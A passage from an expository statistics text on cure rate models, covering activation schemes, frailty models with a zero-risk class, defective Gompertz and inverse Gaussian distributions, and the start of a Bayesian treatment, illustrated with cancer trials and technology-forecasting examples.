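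| Years | Event-free, first cause | Event-free, random cause | Event-free, last cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 45.5% | 66.0% | 83.8% |
| 10 | 28.2% | 45.3% | 65.6% |
| 20 | 17.7% | 25.2% | 37.2% |
| 40 | 14.0% | 15.1% | 17.1% |
| ∞ | 13.5% | 13.5% | 13.5% |

The median waiting time of the whole population is 4.3 years if the first cause triggers the event, 8.6 if a random one does and 14.8 if the last does. With the first cause, the hazard starts at 20% a year and only falls. With the last, it starts at 2.7% a year, rises to a peak of 5.8% around year 16 and then falls. It starts low because at first only units with a single cause can have the event.

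Between these extremes, the event may require a threshold number of active causes. Gómez, Gallardo and colleagues (2022), in *A general class of promotion time cure rate models*, describe versions with a fixed threshold and with a random threshold independent of N. Such a threshold cannot always be estimated from data. Rodrigues, Cordeiro and Bazan, in *An Extended Exponentiated-G-Negative Binomial Family with Threshold Effect*, give it a geometric distribution, which is equivalent to letting each newly active cause trigger the event with a fixed probability ω. The survival function then contains ω only in the product ωθ, so an average of ten causes that each trigger the event with probability 20% gives the same curve as an average of two that always trigger it.

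### Several routes or several required breakthroughs

First activation fits the earlier description of a technology with several workable routes, any one of which is enough. N = 0 means no route works, so π has the intended meaning.

The count must include only the routes that work. Borges, Rodrigues and Balakrishnan, in *Correlated destructive generalized power series cure rate models and associated inference*, criticize most cure models for cancer for assuming that every damaged cell becomes cancerous and that the cells do so independently. Both assumptions matter for routes too. Suppose there are ten candidate routes, each with a 20% chance of working, so that two work on average. If the routes are independent, the probability that none works is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Now suppose that all ten rely on one shared idea, which has a 50% chance of being sound. If it is sound, each route independently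 has a 40% chance of working, and if it isn't, none works. Two still work on average, but the probability that none works is about 50%.

The model of Borges and colleagues has a correlation parameter for this purpose. With a Poisson-type count whose mean stays at 2, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.5 raises π from 14% to 37%. Gómez and colleagues derive the same survival curve by assuming a Poisson number of clusters, each containing a geometric number of cells. They present the curve as new, although it is the special case of the earlier model in which treatment eliminates no cells. In their general model, π depends only on the number of clusters. If clusters represent approaches to a technology and cells represent variants of each approach, adding variants doesn't change the probability that the technology arrives, but it does bring the date forward. With two clusters on average, raising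 the average cluster size from one variant to three cuts the median waiting time, given that the event happens, from 3.3 to 1.2 years.

The last-activation formula treats N = 0 wrongly for a technology that needs several breakthroughs, even though last activation seems the natural model when all of them are necessary. The formula assumes that the event never occurs when N = 0. That is right for a tumour with no surviving cells, but a project with no breakthroughs left to make is already finished. As a result, raising the average number of required breakthroughs from 2 to 4 lowers π, the probability that the technology never arrives, from 13.5% to 1.8%, when more obstacles should not make success more likely.

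We can repair this by using the fact that the technology does not exist yet, so at least one breakthrough is missing. Given that N is at least 1,

S(t) = [1 − G(F₁(t))] / [1 − G(0)],

which falls to zero. Every required breakthrough eventually comes, so the technology does too. A positive π needs another source, such as a breakthrough that nobody can make. If each one is possible with probability q, independently of the others, qF₁(t) replaces F₁(t) and

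π = [1 − G(q)] / [1 − G(0)].

With q = 0.9 and a Poisson count, π is 21% when the mean is 2 and 34% when it is 4, so more requirements now make the technology less likely, as they should.

The two readings also differ in how much a wait without success raises the probability that the technology never arrives. With two workable routes on average, ten years without the event raise it from 14% to 48%. With two required breakthroughs on average and q = 0.9, they raise it only from 21% to 31%, because a delay is expected when several things have to happen.

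Real projects may have several routes that each need several breakthroughs. The first-activation formula still applies if S₁(t) describes a whole route. For a route that needs three breakthroughs, each with an exponential waiting time averaging 10 years, F₁(t) = (1 − exp(−t/10))³. With a Poisson number of routes averaging 2, π stays at 14%, but the median waiting time, given that the event happens, rises from 3.3 years with one breakthrough per route to 10.7 years with three.

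### Letting the data choose the count

Without covariates or a formula for S₁(t), no amount of data can identify the distribution of N. G(s) increases continuously from π to 1, so it has an inverse, and S₁(t) = G⁻¹(S(t)) reproduces any survival curve with a plateau at π. In the earlier mixture example, π = 0.2 and half of all units are still event-free at about year 10. The curve passes through that point if the share of causes still dormant at year 10 is 37% with at most one cause per unit, 56% with a Poisson count, or 74% with a geometric count. It also passes through that point with a Poisson count and last activation if 22% of causes are still dormant.

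Even with a fixed formula for S₁(t), the estimate of π depends on the distribution assumed for the number of causes. For the ten invented patients with exponential waiting times, the best estimate is zero with a geometric count, 0.32 in the mixture model and 0.19 in the promotion-time model. With the geometric count, the likelihood keeps rising as the causes become more numerous and slower, and the fitted curve approaches S(t) = 1/(1 + 0.127t). Under this curve, the hazard falls like 1/t and the event is certain to happen eventually. Up to year 10 the curve stays within 2.5 percentage points of the fitted mixture, and the ten records are only 13% less probable under it than under the mixture.

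Larger samples with covariates can separate the models better. Rodrigues, de Castro and colleagues analysed 417 patients from a melanoma trial of high-dose interferon, which enrolled patients between 1991 and 1995 and followed them until 1998. The event was death, 56% of the records were censored, and the only covariate was a nodule category graded from 1 to 4. The estimate of ν was practically zero, which corresponds to the geometric model. The three models had the same number of parameters, and their maximised log-likelihoods were −517.6 for the mixture model, −513.3 for the promotion-time model and −509.7 for the geometric model. The data are about 37 times as probable under the geometric model as under the promotion-time model, and about 2,700 times as probable as under the mixture model. The estimated cured share falls from 65% in category 1 to 29% in category 4.

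This is good evidence about the shape of the curves but weaker evidence about cells. In the fitted geometric model, the ratio of the hazard in category 4 to that in category 1 starts at about 4.6 and falls towards 2. This ratio must stay constant in the promotion-time model, and it must grow in a mixture model whose covariates affect only the incidence. A geometric count is one explanation for a shrinking ratio, but unrecorded differences between patients could also produce one. The geometric model corresponds to ν = 0, the lowest value ν can take, so a more variable count might have fitted better.

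The activation scheme raises the same difficulty. *Cure models with adaptive activation for modeling cancer survival* (2024) introduces a parameter that covers first activation, last activation and other schemes, and proves when the data can identify the model. In its illustrations, models that fixed the wrong scheme could perform poorly, while the adaptive model gave appropriate results. Computation is a smaller obstacle. In *Two alternative estimation procedures for the negative binomial cure rate model*, Gallardo and Bolfarine used versions of the EM algorithm to fit a negative binomial model with an activation scheme and reported satisfactory simulation results.

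Yin and Ibrahim tested whether the linking parameter a can be estimated. They simulated data with a = 0.5, gave the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 a prior probability of 20% each, and averaged the posterior probabilities over 500 data sets. With 300 patients, the true value received 18%, slightly below its prior probability, and the mixture model received 37%. The true value reached 28% with 1,000 patients and 49% with 2,000, by which point the promotion-time model had dropped to about zero. Conditions were favourable because 30% of the simulated patients were censored and, by the model's formula, about 26% were cured, so the data contained nearly every event that would ever occur.

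They conclude that data are "usually not very informative" about a, and that estimating it may have no advantage over fixing it. When they analysed relapse or death among all 427 patients in the interferon trial, estimating a generally gave wider intervals than fixing it. Part of the reason is that the coefficients change meaning with a. Suppose a drug raises π from 20% to 40%. Its coefficient is −0.56 at a = 0, where it is the logarithm of a ratio of expected counts, and −0.98 at a = 1, where it is the logarithm of an odds ratio. Yin and Ibrahim recommend their method because it averages the coefficients over the values of a, but this mixes different scales. Averaging the cured share would avoid the problem, because it means the same thing at every a.

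## Frailty models in which some units carry no risk

Units can differ in risk even when there are no hidden causes to count. One machine may have a worse bearing than another, and one patient a weaker immune system. Frailty models represent all such unrecorded differences with one number per unit, the frailty Z, which multiplies a hazard that all units share. A unit with Z = 0 never has the event.

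### Averaging over frailties

Let h₀(t) be the shared hazard and H₀(t) its cumulative hazard. A unit with frailty z has the hazard z·h₀(t), so its survival function is exp(−z·H₀(t)). Nobody observes z, so the survival function of a unit picked at random is the average over all frailties:

S(t) = E[exp(−Z·H₀(t))].

Doubling every frailty and halving h₀(t) would change nothing, so analysts usually fix the mean of Z at 1.

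Suppose H₀(t) grows without bound. Then exp(−z·H₀(t)) falls to zero for any positive z, however small, and stays at 1 if z is zero. The average therefore tends to the share of units with no risk:

π = P(Z = 0).

If H₀(t) levels off instead, units with a positive frailty may also never have the event, and π = E[exp(−Z·H₀(∞))] is larger than P(Z = 0). Scudilio, Calsavara and colleagues build cure models by putting a gamma-distributed frailty on a defective baseline, so some units never have the event although none has zero risk.

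### Sorting in a population with two levels of risk

Differentiating S(t) shows that the population hazard is h₀(t) times the average frailty of the units that have not had the event by time t. That average falls over time because units with high frailties tend to have the event first. For example, if 500 units have a constant hazard of 20% a year and another 500 have 2%, the average hazard starts at 11% and falls toward 2%.

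| Years | High-risk units still waiting | Low-risk units still waiting | Population hazard | Population hazard if the low-risk units had no risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 184 | 452 | 7.2% | 5.4% |
| 10 | 68 | 409 | 4.6% | 2.4% |
| 20 | 9 | 335 | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| 40 | 0 | 225 | 2.0% | under 0.01% |

As in the mixture model, the population hazard falls although no unit's own hazard changes. Here the population hazard never drops below 2%, so every unit eventually has the event. In the last column, the low-risk units have a frailty of zero, so the model is a mixture cure model with π = 50%.

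Aalen (1992), in *Modelling Heterogeneity in Survival Analysis by the Compound Poisson Distribution*, attributes any observed change in a population hazard to two influences, real change in the individual hazards and the early departure of high-risk individuals. These can work in opposite directions, for example under gamma frailty.

### Gamma frailty has no zero class

The gamma distribution is the most common choice for Z because the average then has a simple formula. With mean 1 and variance δ,

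S(t) = (1 + δH₀(t))^(−1/δ) and h(t) = h₀(t)/(1 + δH₀(t)).

Lecture notes from the University of Oslo describe the population hazard as "pulled down" with a strength that depends on δ. If each unit's hazard rises in proportion to time, h₀(t) = ct, the population hazard still peaks and then falls roughly like 2/(δt).

But S(t) goes to zero whenever H₀(t) grows without bound. A gamma distribution can give many units a frailty very close to zero, but it gives none a frailty of exactly zero, so every unit eventually has the event. With a constant baseline hazard λ, the population hazard is λ/(1 + δλt), which falls like 1/t. For λ = 3% a year and δ = 1, it is 1/(33.3 + t), one of the four hazards compared earlier. Units with constant but unequal hazards can produce the same curve as identical units whose hazards all decline.

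### Aalen's compound Poisson frailty

Aalen wanted a frailty distribution that varies continuously among most units but also leaves some with no risk at all. He introduced one in 1988, and his 1992 paper develops it as an extension of a family of distributions due to Hougaard. Each unit receives a random number of "hits", N, which is Poisson with mean ρ. Each hit has a random size that follows a gamma distribution with shape k and rate b, and the frailty is the sum of the sizes:

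Z = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N, with Z = 0 if N = 0.

The zero class therefore has probability P(Z = 0) = exp(−ρ). For a single hit, the average of exp(−X·H₀(t)) is (1 + H₀(t)/b)^(−k). For n independent hits it is the n-th power of that, and averaging over the Poisson number of hits leads to

S(t) = exp(−ρ[1 − (1 + H₀(t)/b)^(−k)]).

As H₀(t) grows, the inner bracket goes to zero and S(t) levels off at exp(−ρ). The mean of Z is ρk/b. If b = ρk, the mean is 1 and the population hazard is h₀(t)·(1 + H₀(t)/b)^(−(k+1)), which eventually falls as t^(−(k+1)) when the baseline hazard is constant. If k shrinks to zero while the mean and variance of Z stay fixed, ρ grows without limit, the proportion of units with Z = 0 goes to zero, and the model approaches gamma frailty.

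The formula also has the form exp(−ρF(t)) of the promotion-time model, where F(t) is the distribution function of a cause whose own hazard varies at random. Without covariates, the two models cannot be told apart. They differ in how covariates usually enter. In a frailty model, a covariate normally multiplies the hazard, which leaves π unchanged because a hazard of zero stays zero. If k = 1 and a covariate doubles every unit's hazard, the ratio of the population hazards starts at 2 and eventually falls to one half, because the high-risk group runs out of susceptible units sooner, like the untreated group in the example of the delaying drug.

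Aalen fitted the model to marriage and fertility data. Among women born in Denmark, marriage rates peak around age 23 and are low after 30. Aalen's explanation is that the women most inclined to marry do so early, and that some of the rest never will. In the fertility data, P(Z = 0) is the probability of being unable to conceive.

Hougaard later fitted the model to 205 Danish patients who had surgery for melanoma, 57 of whom died of the disease. He counted deaths from other causes as censored and adjusted for age, sex and tumour thickness. The estimated share of patients with no risk was 11.6%. The estimate of k was 0.13 with a standard error of 0.22, so the data are compatible with k = 0, which would mean that no patient was free of risk. Allowing for frailty raised the coefficient for tumour thickness from 0.15 in an ordinary Cox model to 0.52. The Cox model underestimates the effect because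 patients who survive long with a thick tumour tend to be less frail in other ways.

### Identical or varied risk among the susceptible

In the mixture cure model without covariates, all susceptible units have the same frailty. Wienke, Locatelli and Yashin (2006), in *The Modelling of a Cure Fraction in Bivariate Time-to-Event Data*, trace the combination of a zero class with a continuous frailty among the rest to Longini and Halloran, who proposed it in 1996. Its survival function is

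S(t) = π + (1 − π) E[exp(−Z·H₀(t))],

where the average covers susceptible units only. As *A Weibull Mixture Cure Frailty Model for High-dimensional Covariates* (2024) points out, it becomes the usual mixture model if Z is always 1 and an ordinary frailty model if everyone is susceptible. In this model, π and the spread of risk are separate parameters. Aalen's model links them, since the variance of Z is (k + 1)/(ρk) and so always exceeds 1/ρ. A zero class of 20% requires a variance above 0.62, whereas in the plain mixture the variance is only 0.25.

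Allowing for extra variation in risk among susceptible units usually lowers the estimate of π. In the mixture model, the curve flattens because few susceptible units remain. When risks vary, it also flattens because the highest-risk units tend to have the event first, leaving lower-risk units that can still have it. The table shows the percentage of units still event-free under three models whose curves agree to within 0.3 percentage points for the first ten years. The first column is the earlier example with π = 0.2 and a hazard of 10% a year for susceptible units. The other two have a constant baseline hazard of 8% a year, with k = 1 and ρ = 5.96 for the compound Poisson frailty and δ = 0.35 for the gamma frailty.

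| Years | Plain mixture | Compound Poisson frailty | Gamma frailty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68.5% | 68.7% | 68.8% |
| 10 | 49.4% | 49.4% | 49.4% |
| 20 | 30.8% | 28.3% | 28.1% |
| 40 | 21.5% | 12.5% | 11.7% |
| 100 | 20.0% | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| ∞ | 20% | 0.3% | 0% |

Allowing hazards to vary among susceptible patients also lowers the estimate of π for the ten invented patients. The estimate is 0.32 if all susceptible patients have the same constant hazard, 0.10 if each patient's hazard is multiplied by a gamma-distributed factor with mean 1 and variance 0.5, and zero if the variance is 1. The ten records are at most 13% less probable under the models with varied hazards than under the plain mixture.

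### Breast cancer in Swedish twins

Wienke and colleagues compared three frailty distributions on a much larger data set, 5,857 pairs of female twins from the Swedish Twin Register. The women were born between 1886 and 1925, and 715 of them developed breast cancer during follow-up, which ran from around 1960 until October 2000. Twins help reveal frailty because a cancer in one suggests a higher risk in the other. All three models let the baseline hazard grow exponentially with age.

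The estimated share of susceptible women was 10% with a log-normal frailty, 20% with a gamma frailty and 34% with Aalen's compound Poisson frailty. Wienke and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates depend heavily on the choice of distribution. Even if the compound Poisson is the right distribution, its estimate is imprecise, because k was 0.052 with a standard error of 0.096. With the variance of Z held fixed, raising k by one standard error would reduce the susceptible share from 34% to 15%, and lowering k to zero would make every woman susceptible. If the twins are treated as 11,714 unrelated women, the records are only about 1.4 times as probable under a gamma model with 22% susceptible as under one in which all women are susceptible.

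Most of the disagreement concerns women whose risk is tiny but not zero. We can use the published parameters to calculate how many susceptible women in each model have more than 1% of that group's average risk.

| Frailty distribution | Susceptible | Susceptible with more than 1% of the average risk |
|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | 10% | 10% |
| Gamma | 20% | 11% |
| Compound Poisson | 34% | 12% |

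The last column hardly varies. With these parameters, the gamma and compound Poisson distributions give many susceptible women a frailty very close to zero, whereas the log-normal gives few women such a low frailty, so the model has to count almost all low-risk women as immune. We can estimate from the data roughly how many women face an appreciable risk, but we can't distinguish a risk of zero from one too small to matter in a lifetime. The estimate of π depends on this distinction, even though it is unimportant to a doctor.

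### Sorting or decay

A falling population hazard may therefore come from sorting, from a decline in each unit's own hazard, or from both. According to the University of Oslo notes, if each unit can have the event only once, the data cannot identify the frailty unless one assumes a form for the baseline hazard. Every population curve is consistent both with identical units whose shared hazard changes over time and with units whose hazards differ.

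Repeated events can distinguish differences between units from a hazard that falls over time within each unit. Suppose a workshop repairs machines after each failure, and the hazard across all machines is 1/(33.3 + t) at time t since the last repair. If the machines have different constant hazards, those that failed early the first time will tend to fail early again. If the machines are identical and each becomes safer with time since its last repair, the first waiting time does not predict the next.

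Both processes seem to affect the lifetimes of amalgam fillings in 32 dental patients, an example in the Oslo notes. Several fillings in the same mouth share one frailty, so they provide repeated observations of it. The fitted frailty has a variance of 0.85 (standard error 0.31), which suggests that some patients lose fillings much faster than others. The hazard of each filling also falls with its age t, roughly in proportion to t^−0.57.

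A single unit with a single possible event offers no such comparison, because its history is one stretch of time without the event, which has the same probability under both explanations. Suppose a machine that nobody has ever repaired, with the hazard 1/(33.3 + t), has run for 50 years without a failure. If machines differ, it is probably one of the safer ones, and its expected hazard has dropped from 3% to 1.2% a year as the evidence accumulated. If all machines are alike, its actual hazard has dropped from 3% to 1.2% a year, and the forecast for next year is the same as if they differ.

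## Defective distributions

A population's hazard can also fall because every unit's hazard falls. Some standard distributions describe such a decline if we let one of their parameters leave its usual range. Their total probability is then less than one, and we can calculate π from the fitted parameters instead of adding it as a separate one. Rocha (2016), in *Defective Models for Cure Rate Modeling*, found two such distributions in the literature, the Gompertz and the inverse Gaussian.

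### The Gompertz distribution with a negative parameter

The Gompertz hazard is

h(t) = b·exp(at), with b > 0.

Actuaries use it with a positive a, because the death rate of adults rises roughly exponentially with age. But the formula also works with a negative a. Adding up the hazard gives

H(t) = (b/a)(exp(at) − 1), so that S(t) = exp(−(b/a)(exp(at) − 1)).

If a is negative, exp(at) goes to zero and H(t) levels off at −b/a. Therefore

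π = exp(b/a),

which lies between 0 and 1 because b/a is negative. The hazard that starts at 3% a year and halves every 20 years has b = 0.03 and a = −0.035, which gives the π of 42% found earlier.

With θ = −b/a and F(t) = 1 − exp(at), the cumulative hazard is θF(t). The defective Gompertz is therefore the promotion-time model with exponential promotion times of rate −a. For the ten invented patients, the Gompertz fit is the same curve as the earlier promotion-time fit, with b = 0.121, a = −0.072 and π again 0.19.

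Haybittle applied this distribution to breast cancer in 1959, decades before Yakovlev and Tsodikov published the promotion-time model. Cantor and Shuster used a modified version for childhood cancers in 1992, and Gieser and colleagues added covariates in 1998. *The Bivariate Defective Gompertz Distribution Based on Clayton Copula* (2020) describes the shape of the hazard as an important limitation, because the hazard can only fall when *a* is negative. In many diseases, the risk of relapse rises before it falls.

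### A random process that may never arrive

The inverse Gaussian distribution comes from physics. In 1915 Schrödinger studied how long a particle that moves randomly, but with a steady drift, takes to first reach a given point. Suppose a process starts at zero, drifts by μ a year and fluctuates randomly with a variance of σ² a year. The event happens when the process first reaches a threshold at distance d. The process is certain to reach the threshold if μ is positive, taking d/μ years on average, but it may never do so if μ is negative.

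To find the probability that it does, replace the process with a walk that takes small steps of size s, up with probability p and down with probability 1 − p. Let r be the probability that the walk ever gets one step above its present position. Either it steps up at once, or it steps down and then has to climb two steps, so

r = p + (1 − p)r².

The solutions are r = 1 and r = p/(1 − p). A walk that drifts downwards has a highest point, so r cannot be 1 and must be p/(1 − p). The threshold is d/s steps up, so the probability of ever reaching it is r^(d/s).

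To match the drift and variance of the process, p has to be ½(1 + μs/σ²). For small steps, r is then close to exp(2μs/σ²), and r^(d/s) tends to exp(2μd/σ²). With a negative μ, this means

P(the process ever reaches the threshold) = exp(−2d|μ|/σ²), and π = 1 − exp(−2d|μ|/σ²).

For example, if d = 10, μ = −0.1 and σ = 3, the exponent is −2 × 10 × 0.1/9 = −0.22. The process reaches the threshold with probability 80%, so π is 20%.

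Papers on cure models usually set d to 1 and write a for the drift and b for the variance, so that π = 1 − exp(2a/b). The survival function is

S(t) = 1 − Φ((at − 1)/√(bt)) − exp(2a/b)·Φ((−at − 1)/√(bt)),

where Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With a negative a, the first Φ goes to 0 and the second to 1, which leaves the same π. Whitmore called the distribution with negative drift defective in 1979. Balka, Desmond and McNicholas investigated it as a cure model in 2009 and 2011, using both likelihood and Bayesian methods.

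Changing the drift from |μ| to −|μ| multiplies the density f(t) by exp(−2d|μ|/σ²). This factor does not depend on t, so the waiting times of the units that arrive have the same distribution for a drift of −0.1 as for +0.1. Their mean is d/|μ|. The table uses d = 10 and σ = 3.

| Drift per year | Event by year 10 | By year 30 | By year 100 | Ever | Mean wait, if the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
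| +0.5 | 47% | 81% | 98% | 100% | 20 years |
| +0.1 | 33% | 60% | 82% | 100% | 100 years |
| 0 | 29% | 54% | 74% | 100% | infinite |
| −0.1 | 26% | 48% | 65% | 80% | 100 years |
| −0.5 | 16% | 27% | 32% | 33% | 20 years |

A stronger drift away from the threshold makes arrival less likely, but the arrivals that still happen come earlier, because a process that does not arrive early is soon too far away. With no drift, the hazard eventually falls like 1/(2t), which has an infinite integral, so the event is certain.

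### Progress towards a milestone

If the process represents progress towards a technical milestone, every project could succeed at the start and chance decides which ones do, so π no longer depends on a hidden class of impossible projects. In the models of the earlier sections, we learn only that the event has not happened yet as we wait. Here the chance of success also depends on the remaining distance. With a drift of −0.5, a project that has covered half the distance has a 57% chance of arriving, up from 33% at the start, regardless of how long it took.

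Knowledge tends to accumulate, so a drift away from the goal makes more sense for research if the goal itself moves. For example, a new power source that has to undercut its rivals falls behind if they become cheaper faster than it does. Similarly, AGI recedes if people raise their standard for it faster than AI systems improve.

If progress only slows down, the model implies that the event is still certain, because random fluctuations eventually carry the process over any threshold even when the drift is zero. This assumes that the fluctuations never die out, which is doubtful for a field that has run out of money or ideas.

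Even with yearly measurements of the distance, the sign of the drift would be hard to learn. After T years, the estimate of the drift has a standard error of σ/√T, or 3/√T in the example. Separating a drift of +0.5 from one of −0.5 by two standard errors would take 36 years, and separating +0.1 from −0.1 would take 900 years.

### Does the sign of a reveal a never-occurring fraction?

Supporters of defective models say that analysts need not decide beforehand whether some units will never have the event. *Regression modeling for cure factors on uterine cancer data* (2025) lets the shape parameter take any real value, and the sign of its estimate determines whether the fitted model includes such units. This has a technical advantage because a = 0 is in the interior of the permitted range, whereas π = 0 in a mixture model is at the edge, where the usual significance tests need correction.

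But a negative estimate of a in a Gompertz model only means that the hazard is falling, which does not guarantee a positive π. For example, the hazard 1/(33.3 + t) falls over time, but the event is still certain to occur. An analyst who fits a Gompertz to data with this hazard will probably estimate a negative a and wrongly report that some subjects will never have the event.

The sign can also be wrong in the other direction. Rocha fitted both distributions to the time between first and second births for a sample of 1,071 Norwegian mothers, 747 of whom had no second child during the study. Both estimates of a were clearly positive, which implies that every mother eventually has a second child, and Rocha calls this clearly untrue. The likely reason is that second births are rare in the first year after the first and then become common, and a Gompertz hazard that rises at the beginning has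 to keep rising.

The two distributions can also disagree about whether π is positive. In a study of 44 leukaemia patients, the Gompertz estimate of a was −1.51, with a 95% confidence interval entirely below zero, and π was 21%. The inverse Gaussian estimate was +0.23, which implies that every patient relapses. The inverse Gaussian fitted slightly better, although neither curve followed the data well. For the ten invented patients, the Gompertz gives a π of 0.19, but the best inverse Gaussian fit has a drift towards the threshold, so its π is zero. The ten records are more than twice as probable under the inverse Gaussian fit as under the Gompertz. The analyst therefore still decides whether π is positive, by choosing the distribution.

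Even when the Gompertz and inverse Gaussian agree on the sign, their estimates of the cured fraction π may be wrong. Among 3,371 American couples, the Kaplan-Meier curve for divorce levels off at 55.7%, which Rocha considers a safe estimate of the share who never divorce. The 95% confidence intervals for π were 45% to 50% with the Gompertz and 50% to 52% with the inverse Gaussian, both below 55.7%.

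### Early data and the limit

These errors arise because the same two parameters describe both survival in the first years and its limit. *A defective cure rate quantile regression model for male breast cancer data* (2021) acknowledges that the parameters have "overloaded functions" because they describe susceptible and immune individuals at once. Any change in a alters the whole Gompertz curve, whereas in a mixture model π can change without changing the latency distribution.

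The dependence is strongest near a = 0. With b = 0.03, lowering a from 0 to −0.03 reduces the probability of the event within ten years only from 26% to 23%, but it raises π from 0 to 37%. Among 1,000 units, the expected number of events in ten years falls by 31, and the standard deviation of either count is about 14.

The usual standard errors for π are unreliable when a is just below zero. They come from the delta method, which multiplies the uncertainty in a and b by the slope of π = exp(b/a), and that slope goes to zero as a approaches zero from below. Suppose the estimates are b = 0.03 and a = −0.003, with a standard error of 0.01 for a. The delta method puts π between 0 and 0.3%, but the 95% interval for a extends down to −0.023, where π would be 27%.

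The same problem appears in Rocha's analysis of the 417 melanoma patients from the interferon trial. The Gompertz estimate of π was 26%. One chapter of the thesis gives it a standard error of 77 percentage points and another gives 34. Neither can be right, because the published standard errors of a and b imply at most 19. An arithmetic slip is a more likely explanation for the larger figure than Rocha's, which is that the Gompertz does not suit these data. The uncertainty is large either way, because with b fixed at its estimate, the confidence interval for a corresponds to values of π from under 0.1% to 47%.

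### The Marshall-Olkin and Kumaraswamy families

Rocha concluded that two distributions were not enough and looked for ways to make them more flexible. The Marshall-Olkin family, which dates from 1997, adds one parameter r to any survival function:

S*(t) = rS(t) / (1 − (1 − r)S(t)).

The Marshall-Olkin transformation multiplies the odds of still being event-free by r at every time t. If the original survival function S(t) levels off above zero, so does the transformed function S*(t), and the odds of never having the event are also multiplied by r. A Marshall-Olkin Gompertz hazard can rise before it falls.

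With this addition, the second-birth data produce a negative a and a π of 34% (95% confidence interval 31% to 37%). The parameter values behind this estimate are odd, though. The underlying Gompertz has a π of about 1 in 18,000, and r is 9,450, with a confidence interval from about 2,100 to 42,000. The Marshall-Olkin inverse Gaussian fits the same data better, but its π is 23% (95% confidence interval 21% to 26%). The two intervals for π do not overlap because they allow for sampling error but not for the choice of distribution.

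The Kumaraswamy family adds two parameters, r and u:

S*(t) = [1 − (1 − S(t))^r]^u.

When r and u are whole numbers, the formula describes a unit with u groups of r parts. A group fails when all its parts have failed, and the unit fails when its first group fails. The same formula would fit a technology with u possible routes that each need r breakthroughs. If there are two routes, each route needs three breakthroughs, and each breakthrough has a 10% chance of never happening, π is (1 − 0.9³)², or about 7%.

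The table compares four fits to the melanoma data, whose Kaplan-Meier curve levels off at 48%. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds 2 points per parameter to a measure of misfit, so a lower AIC is better.

| Distribution | Parameters | π | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gompertz | 2 | 26% | 1,096.5 |
| Inverse Gaussian | 2 | 14% | 1,063.0 |
| Kumaraswamy Gompertz | 4 | 49% | 1,057.3 |
| Kumaraswamy inverse Gaussian | 4 | 41% | 1,061.0 |

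The Kumaraswamy Gompertz has the best AIC, but the plain inverse Gaussian has the best BIC, which penalises parameters more heavily. Choosing the model by BIC instead of AIC therefore lowers the estimate of π from 49% to 14%.

### How much one parameter is worth

A defective model has one parameter fewer than a mixture model with the same latency distribution. Silva Neto and Tomazella (2025), in *Defective regression models for cure rate modeling in Marshall-Olkin family*, call this the primary advantage. It matters most with small samples. More flexible defective models lose much of this advantage because they add parameters. For example, a Kumaraswamy Gompertz has four parameters, while a mixture with a Weibull latency has three.

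Rocha compared the two approaches on simulated data, with Marshall-Olkin distributions and samples of up to 1,000 units. Both estimated π well. The defective models had a lower AIC by 1.8 and 1.1 points on average when the data came from defective models, and by about 0.8 when they came from mixture models. These differences are all smaller than the AIC's 2-point penalty for an extra parameter, so the mixture models fitted slightly better, and the defective models had a lower AIC only because they have one parameter fewer.

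On real data, Rocha's AIC values favour the defective model by far more, but some of them cannot be correct. In the defective inverse Gaussian model, the waiting times of units that have the event follow an ordinary inverse Gaussian, so a mixture with that latency can reproduce every defective curve. The mixture has one extra parameter, so its AIC can be at most 2 points higher. Rocha reports it as 71 points higher for a colon cancer trial and 14 points higher for the second births. The fitting algorithm evidently stopped before it found the best mixture.

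### Covariates and competing risks

Most recent work adds covariates. Silva Neto and Tomazella let covariates act on both a and log b, and the Marshall-Olkin Gompertz fitted best in their application to deaths from colon cancer. *A new approach for Bayesian joint modeling of longitudinal and cure-survival outcomes* (2025) links the defective Gompertz to repeated measurements on the same patients.

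The coefficients are hard to interpret because each one affects both whether the event happens and when. In a Gompertz model with b = 0.161 and a = −0.1, π is 20% and the median time to relapse among patients who relapse is 3.8 years. A drug that doubles a to −0.2 raises π to 45% and also shortens that median to 2.6 years. As in the promotion-time model, a drug that only raises the cured fraction changes both parameters.

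Silpa, Sreedevi and Sankaran (2024), in *Regression analysis of cure rate models with competing risks*, extended both distributions to events with several causes, for patients examined only at intervals. Each cause has its own a and b, and the causes are independent, so π is the product of the probabilities that each one never occurs. In their simulations with the Gompertz, the average error in π hardly shrank as the sample grew from 100 to 500. It fell from 8.1 to 7.9 percentage points in a group with a true π of 15%, and from 9.0 to 8.4 in one with 32%. One reason may be that they drew the cause of each event without regard to its timing, so the data did not quite follow the fitted model. Their table also lists mean squared errors smaller than the squares of these average errors, which is impossible, so the spread of the estimates remains unclear.

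They then analysed 1,486 artificial patient records that imitate an African study of HIV treatment. In these records, 449 patients dropped out of care, 52 died in care and 985 did neither. According to the paper, the Gompertz model gives a π of 54% for women and 48% for men, but the published coefficients imply the reverse. The inverse Gaussian gives 60% for women.

Much of the gap for women comes from the small number of deaths. For women's deaths, the Gompertz estimate of a is −0.071, with a confidence interval from −0.50 to 0.36. At that estimate, 75% of women would never die in care even if none dropped out, compared with 94% under the inverse Gaussian. If b stays at its estimate, the Gompertz share is 96% at the lower end of the interval and zero for any a of zero or more.

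## Bayesian estimation and priors on the never-occurring fraction

Every estimate of π depends on what the analyst assumes about the time after follow-up ends. Choosing an event-time distribution makes that assumption implicitly. A Bayesian analysis can state part of it explicitly as a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of π is before the data are seen. The posterior distribution is the product of the prior and the likelihood, rescaled to integrate to one.

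### Ten patients under two priors

The usual prior for a probability is the beta distribution. Its density is proportional to π^(a−1)(1 − π)^(b−1) and its mean is a/(a + b). If we knew which patients were cured, the posterior would be another beta distribution, with the number of cured patients added to a and the number of susceptible patients added to b. A prior with a + b = 10 therefore counts as much as ten patients whose cure status is known.

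Take a sceptical prior, Beta(1, 9), with a mean of 10%, and a hopeful one, Beta(5, 5), with a mean of 50%. Both can be combined with the records of the ten invented patients, using the mixture model with an exponential latency and a prior on its rate that is flat on a log scale. Averaging over the rate leaves a likelihood for π alone:

L(π) = Σₛ Wₛ π^(5−s) (1 − π)^(5+s).

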